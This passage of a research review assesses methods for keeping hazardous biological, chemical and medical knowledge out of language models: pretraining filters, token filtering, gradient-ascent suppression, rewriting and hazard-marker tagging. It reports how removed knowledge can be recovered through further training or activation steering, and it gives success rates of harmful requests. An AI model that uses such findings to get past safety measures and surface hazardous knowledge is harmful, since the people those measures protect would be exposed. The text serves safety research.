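But the treatment is never the only difference between the models. Researchers who delete 8% of the training text have to replace it with something. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew extra documents from a larger pool, while O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents. Either way, the filtered model may be trained on less science and more of everything else, so a lower score on hazardous biology could partly reflect weaker biology in general. Researchers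 therefore also test the models on harmless subjects close to the hazardous one. They can rarely afford to check how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance. The pretraining runs of O'Brien and colleagues cost $476,000 with only one model for each version of the text.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and deleted those that scored above a chosen threshold. They then pretrained one model on the filtered text and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

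To compare classifiers, the researchers needed documents with known labels, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions from MMLU and had a version of the model without safety training answer questions from WMDP. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from written rules. Running it on the whole training text would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that did nearly as well.

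Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on MMLU, code and ordinary prose did not drop significantly.

Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for each WMDP score, but the standard error from sampling would be about 0.8 points even if they used all 3,668 questions. If the two scores were independent, the share that remained could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and some of the sampling error cancels out. However, the researchers used WMDP scores to compare three filters at several thresholds before choosing one, which tends to make the chosen result look slightly better than it is.

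Because the starting score is so low, it is hard to say where the remaining 5.8 points come from. They could come from knowledge in documents the classifier missed, general science that helps with some questions, or shortcuts in the answer options.

One of the other filters used the small classifier first and the more accurate Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier second, yet the model's WMDP score rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to compare the classifiers. If so, a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to how much knowledge filtering with it will remove. Chen and colleagues left open whether further training could restore what the successful filter had removed.

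### Filtering biology text from larger models

O'Brien and colleagues used more demanding tests and a model that had learned more to begin with. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web, and the last 50 billion were half web text and half other material, including research papers, encyclopedia articles and exam-style questions. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

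Both filters started from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's companion biology collection. The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless, so it deleted only 4.96% of that stage's documents. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

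The companion collection includes the papers on which the test questions are based, so this filter closely targeted the material being tested. A developer who didn't know exactly which facts to remove might do worse.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the two remaining combinations of filters. The table gives scores on the robust subset, which leaves out the questions with the most obvious shortcuts, and on the cloze version, which hides the answer options. "List" means deleting every flagged document, and "classifier" means using the classifier to keep some of them.

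| Main stage | Final stage | Robust multiple choice | Above-chance share | Cloze | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 100% | 36.34% | 100% |
| List | List (strong filter) | 35.37% | 58% | 24.44% | None |
| List | Classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 16% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.25% | 57% | 25.74% | 7% |
| Classifier | List | 36.75% | 65% | 25.19% | 2% |

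With the strong filter, 58% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions remains, calculated as (35.37 − 25)/(42.97 − 25). None of the above-chance cloze score remains, because the filtered model scores slightly below chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives multiple-choice scores of 34.68% and 43.20% for the same two models, which would make the share 53%.

Sampling error is large, but it can't explain why the two tests disagree. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has an error of about ±3 points, which puts the surviving share between roughly 37% and 78%. With 1,076 cloze questions, the surviving share could be as high as 18%. These ranges don't overlap, and all four filtered models show the same pattern. The differences among the four models are mostly within the error, so the table doesn't show which filter removed the most knowledge.

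Filtering did little damage to general performance. The unfiltered model averaged 56.05% on four general benchmarks, and the filtered models averaged between 55.53% and 57.88%.

### Why the two tests disagree

One explanation is that the filtered models know almost none of the facts and get their extra multiple-choice points from cues in the answer options. Three larger models averaged about 30% on the robust subset when shown only the answer options. If 30% is the right score for a model that knows none of the facts, the surviving share is (35.37 − 30)/(42.97 − 30), or 41%, and cues would explain only part of the remaining score.

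An elicitation experiment also suggests that the models use cues to answer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues automatically adjusted the models' activations so that they would answer a small set of held-out questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well at raising filtered models' scores on other multiple-choice questions, but it did not work on the cloze version. If the adjustments had brought out hidden facts, the cloze scores should have risen too. The researchers suspect that the adjustments taught the models general tricks for multiple choice.

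Alternatively, the filtered models may hold knowledge that the cloze test is too crude to detect. A model that has read ordinary biology can often rule out two of four options, which helps most when it can compare them. Gemma-3 4B scored about 9 points higher than the unfiltered model on the robust subset, but its cloze score of 36.15% was about the same. If the cloze test can miss a difference that large, a cloze score at chance doesn't prove that a model knows nothing.

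The true share of knowledge that survived probably lies between the two figures. Filtering seems to have removed most of the specialised facts but left enough general biology, and enough cues, for the model to guess better than chance. With only one of the tests, an experimenter would have reported either that more than half of the knowledge survived or that none did.

The filter might also have lowered the multiple-choice scores by deleting exam-style documents, which would have given the models less practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving the weakly filtered and unfiltered models the same extra multiple-choice practice. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, so the gap between them barely changed, which suggests that lack of practice did not cause it. The researchers did not repeat the check on the strong filter, which deleted nearly twice as many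 documents from the final stage, where most of the exam-style text was.

### Further training and open books

Because the filtered models were not trained on most of the relevant text, they can help to show whether retraining an unlearned model restores old knowledge or teaches it again. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with the unfiltered model after circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They then trained all the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The circuit-broken model's biology score recovered quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This suggests that the articles did not teach the knowledge being tested, so the circuit-broken model must still have had it.

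They also trained the models on the companion biology collection for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier unlearned models had. Any gain from this training is at least partly new learning, because the collection contains sources of the test questions. The result shows how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, which matters for models with downloadable weights. It is weaker evidence of what the models knew at the start.

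A filtered model could also fail a biology test because it no longer understands biological language. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues helps rule this out. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper, so they could evidently read the text, follow the question and pick out an answer, and without the abstract they were missing only the fact itself. The test is fairly easy, though, because a model can sometimes find the answer by matching words in the abstract to words in the options.

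Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models do badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of elicitation than either did alone, but no combination held up when models were both trained further on the biology collection and tested open-book.

### False biology documents

Adding false documents might help more than only deleting true ones, because the model would learn wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology collection in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced most of the content with scrambled school-level cell biology. For a harmless fact such as gallium's melting point, which is about 30 °C, the subtle version might give 74 °C, while the scrambled version might substitute a garbled statement about mitochondria.

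The researchers mixed these documents into the final stage of training. The false documents seemed to slightly slow the models' later learning of true biology, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Otherwise, they had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Although text full of errors should not teach correct facts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it helped the models exploit cues in the test by making them more familiar with biological vocabulary. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models never formed a consistent false belief. When Slocum and colleagues succeeded in creating false beliefs, their documents all supported the same claim. The rewriting model may also have left some true statements in place.

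If a model trained on rewritten documents scores higher than one trained without them, the documents may have preserved the facts or only taught the model the language of the subject.

### Deleting tokens instead of documents

A long article may contain only one hazardous sentence, so deleting the whole article also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about real hazards, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

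A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus", for example, can be a term from medicine or computer security. The researchers then tried two treatments. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them.

They measured the effect in four ways:

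- **Loss on medical text.** When models lost the same amount of medical ability, those with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those with document filtering. The largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.
- **Multiple choice.** The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and other subjects, with a slight loss in biology from token filtering.
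- **Cloze scoring.** The differences between models were similar to those in multiple choice.
- **Free answers.** Claude Sonnet 4 graded replies to common health questions. With token filtering, the text of the paper puts the fall in correctness at ten times, while a figure caption puts it at up to twenty. Document filtering had a milder effect.

The factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any that Rathi and Radford trained. In training of this kind, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so their largest model used about 900 times as much as their smallest. They also note that loss is not an entirely fair measure of loss masking, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict the words on which loss is measured.

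Multiple-choice and cloze scoring agree here, unlike in the biology experiments. This may be because medical exam questions contain fewer shortcuts than WMDP, or because the medical filters removed more of the surrounding subject matter. The free answers support the second explanation. Some were fluent but false, and others fell into loops, such as one that described bone cysts as a kind of bacteria and then kept repeating "bacteria". A model that writes like this lacks medical vocabulary as well as the facts. Its low scores show that it can't discuss medicine, but it may still know an isolated medical fact that it picked up in plain language.

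### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Documents removed by a filter can still serve as examples of what not to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first deleted the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted documents, which made the model less likely to produce that text. Their models had up to 1 billion parameters.

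Small models score close to chance on medical exams, so Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability each model assigned to the wording of the right answer. DETER reduced this probability much more than filtering did. They also counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after DETER.

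The smaller number, a hundred thousand tokens, is about the length of one novel, far too little to teach a model medicine. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so the filtered model could probably catch up with it on medical papers by learning how such papers are written. The slower recovery after DETER is an obstacle to someone retraining the model, but it doesn't measure missing facts.

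The low probability of right answers is also ambiguous, since it could reflect either suppression or ignorance. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining lowered that probability more than DETER did, yet the RMU model caught up after only 150,000 tokens. Gradient ascent can suppress the wording of an answer without removing the model's other ways of reaching the fact, as happened in the unlearning experiments with famous people. Testing DETER on larger models, where multiple-choice scores are above chance, would help to distinguish suppression from ignorance.

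### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting text is a more direct test than deleting it of whether framing affects a model's knowledge, because rewriting changes the framing of a fact and is meant to keep the information, while deletion removes the fact in every framing. The Safety Pretraining project of Maini and colleagues is the largest public example of rewriting. It produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text and a family of models with 1.7 billion parameters.

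One project scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, with explanations of the risks. Documents scoring 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues and moral lessons. The project also inserted a special tag at random places in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

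The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded as each part was added. This share was measured after harmless training on mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz with no answer options.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Safe documents only | 43.8% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
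| With rewritten documents | 33.6% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| With tags and guided search as well | 8.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

Several changes together produced the fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, so rewriting accounts for only part of it. The separate steps also confirm that the success rate doesn't track knowledge. Training on safe documents alone removed the harmful text and left the model knowing less, yet more of the harmful requests succeeded. The guided search operates only while the model is generating text and doesn't change its parameters, so it can lower the success rate without removing any knowledge.

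Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting preserves important facts, but their evidence, which comes from general benchmarks, is thin. MMLU scores of 27% to 29% are so close to chance that the test could hardly detect a loss of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the model trained with rewritten documents did slightly worse than the model trained only on safe ones, although rewriting was supposed to restore missing information.

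*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. They trained similar models on safe text and switched to the rewritten and other safety material at different times. The model that had this material from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA. Those that switched after 20% and 60% of their training scored 10.0% and 5.8%, and the one that never switched scored 6.0%. This could mean that rewritten text restores general facts. But all four scores are far below those that Maini and colleagues reported for models of the same size, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and neither is conclusive.

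There is even less evidence about hazardous technical knowledge. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues report testing for it, with WMDP or a similar benchmark, on models trained with rewritten text. Sam and colleagues measured compliance, unnecessary refusals and general ability. They also trained linear probes to separate safe passages from harmful ones, but these test whether a model recognises harmful text, not whether it knows the facts in it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one of the Safety Pretraining models, but they chose the filtered one and measured its compliance.

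The rewriting rules make the outcome hard to predict. The rewriting model had to preserve information and also make every sentence safe when read alone. It can do both for the history of a massacre, since the date and place are not dangerous. But the two rules conflict when a sentence contains a hazardous technical detail, and a rewriting model that followed the safety rule would drop that detail.

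It is also unclear how much technical text went through the process at all. The scoring was designed for harmful web content, so a dry paper about a virus might have scored 0.

A direct test would compare three models: one trained on the original hazardous documents, one with those documents deleted and one with them rewritten. Experimenters would have to confirm that the rewritten text contains each tested fact. They would also have to present the original and rewritten documents in the same number of different wordings, because variety alone can make facts easier to retrieve. They would ask each model about each fact in more than one direction and format. If the model trained on the rewritten documents answered as well as the one trained on the originals, the new framing would have made little difference to what the model knew. If it answered no better than the model trained without the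 documents, the new framing would have kept the facts from being learned, or at least from being recalled in those tests.

### Tagging text without removing it

Tagging leaves the hazardous sentences unchanged and adds a signal that marks them. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained this way still learns the hazardous facts, so a user might be able to extract them. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) accept that the model keeps the facts and try to control when it states them, using a method they call token inoculation.

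In one experiment, researchers took finished chat models and trained them further on documents from WMDP's biology collection, with a special marker before each sentence that a program had scored as hazardous, about 40% of the sentences. They then trained the models to answer questions about the hazardous material when the reply began with the marker and to refuse when it didn't. The company running the model controls the marker and leaves it out in normal use. A user who types it into a question gets a refusal slightly more often, because the model learned to respond to the marker only at the start of its own reply.

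This lets researchers test the same parameters on the same questions with refusal on or off. The table gives results for WMDP's biology questions, which the models answered by writing their choice of option.

| Model | Correct before training | Correct with marker | Correct without marker | Refused without marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 80.4% | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 17.6% | 78.1% |
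| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 85.0% |

Without the marker, every model scores well below the 25% that blind guessing would give, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Qwen's low score came almost entirely from refusals. It answered 13.7% of the questions and got 10.1% of all the questions right, so about 74% of its answers were correct. With the marker, it scored slightly higher than before the training.

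The high scores with the marker might partly reflect new learning, since the training questions came from the same collection as many of the test questions. This effect is probably small, because the scores are close to the original models' scores.

The same split appears when the models write their answers without being given options. Before the training, Qwen answered 42.7% of the biology questions correctly. Lee and colleagues gave the inoculated model an extra round of refusal training, after which it answered 1.3% correctly without the marker and 43.6% with it. After the same extra round, a model that had been trained only to refuse answered 0.6% correctly without the marker and 0.5% with it. This second model had started from the same chat model and had probably kept most of the same facts, but it had never learned to associate the marker with answering. An elicitation method that works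 on one model can therefore reveal nothing about another that has kept as many of the facts.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the hazardous answers. In 24 training runs, they varied how many of the answers given with the marker were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones about virology, though the correlation was moderate (0.54).

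Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. After training to refuse medical questions, their models with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. But telling medicine from everyday requests is much easier than telling hazardous biology from harmless virology, because a model can recognize medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. In a separate test, the same filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that a model without the knowledge would also struggle to make fine distinctions within a subject.

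The models in the marker experiment had already learned most of their biology before they saw any markers. The results show that a tag can control whether a model states a fact, but they don't show whether tagging from the start of training would change how well the model learns that fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect of that kind with tags for unreliable sources, but Lee and colleagues leave to future work the question of training with hazard markers from the start.
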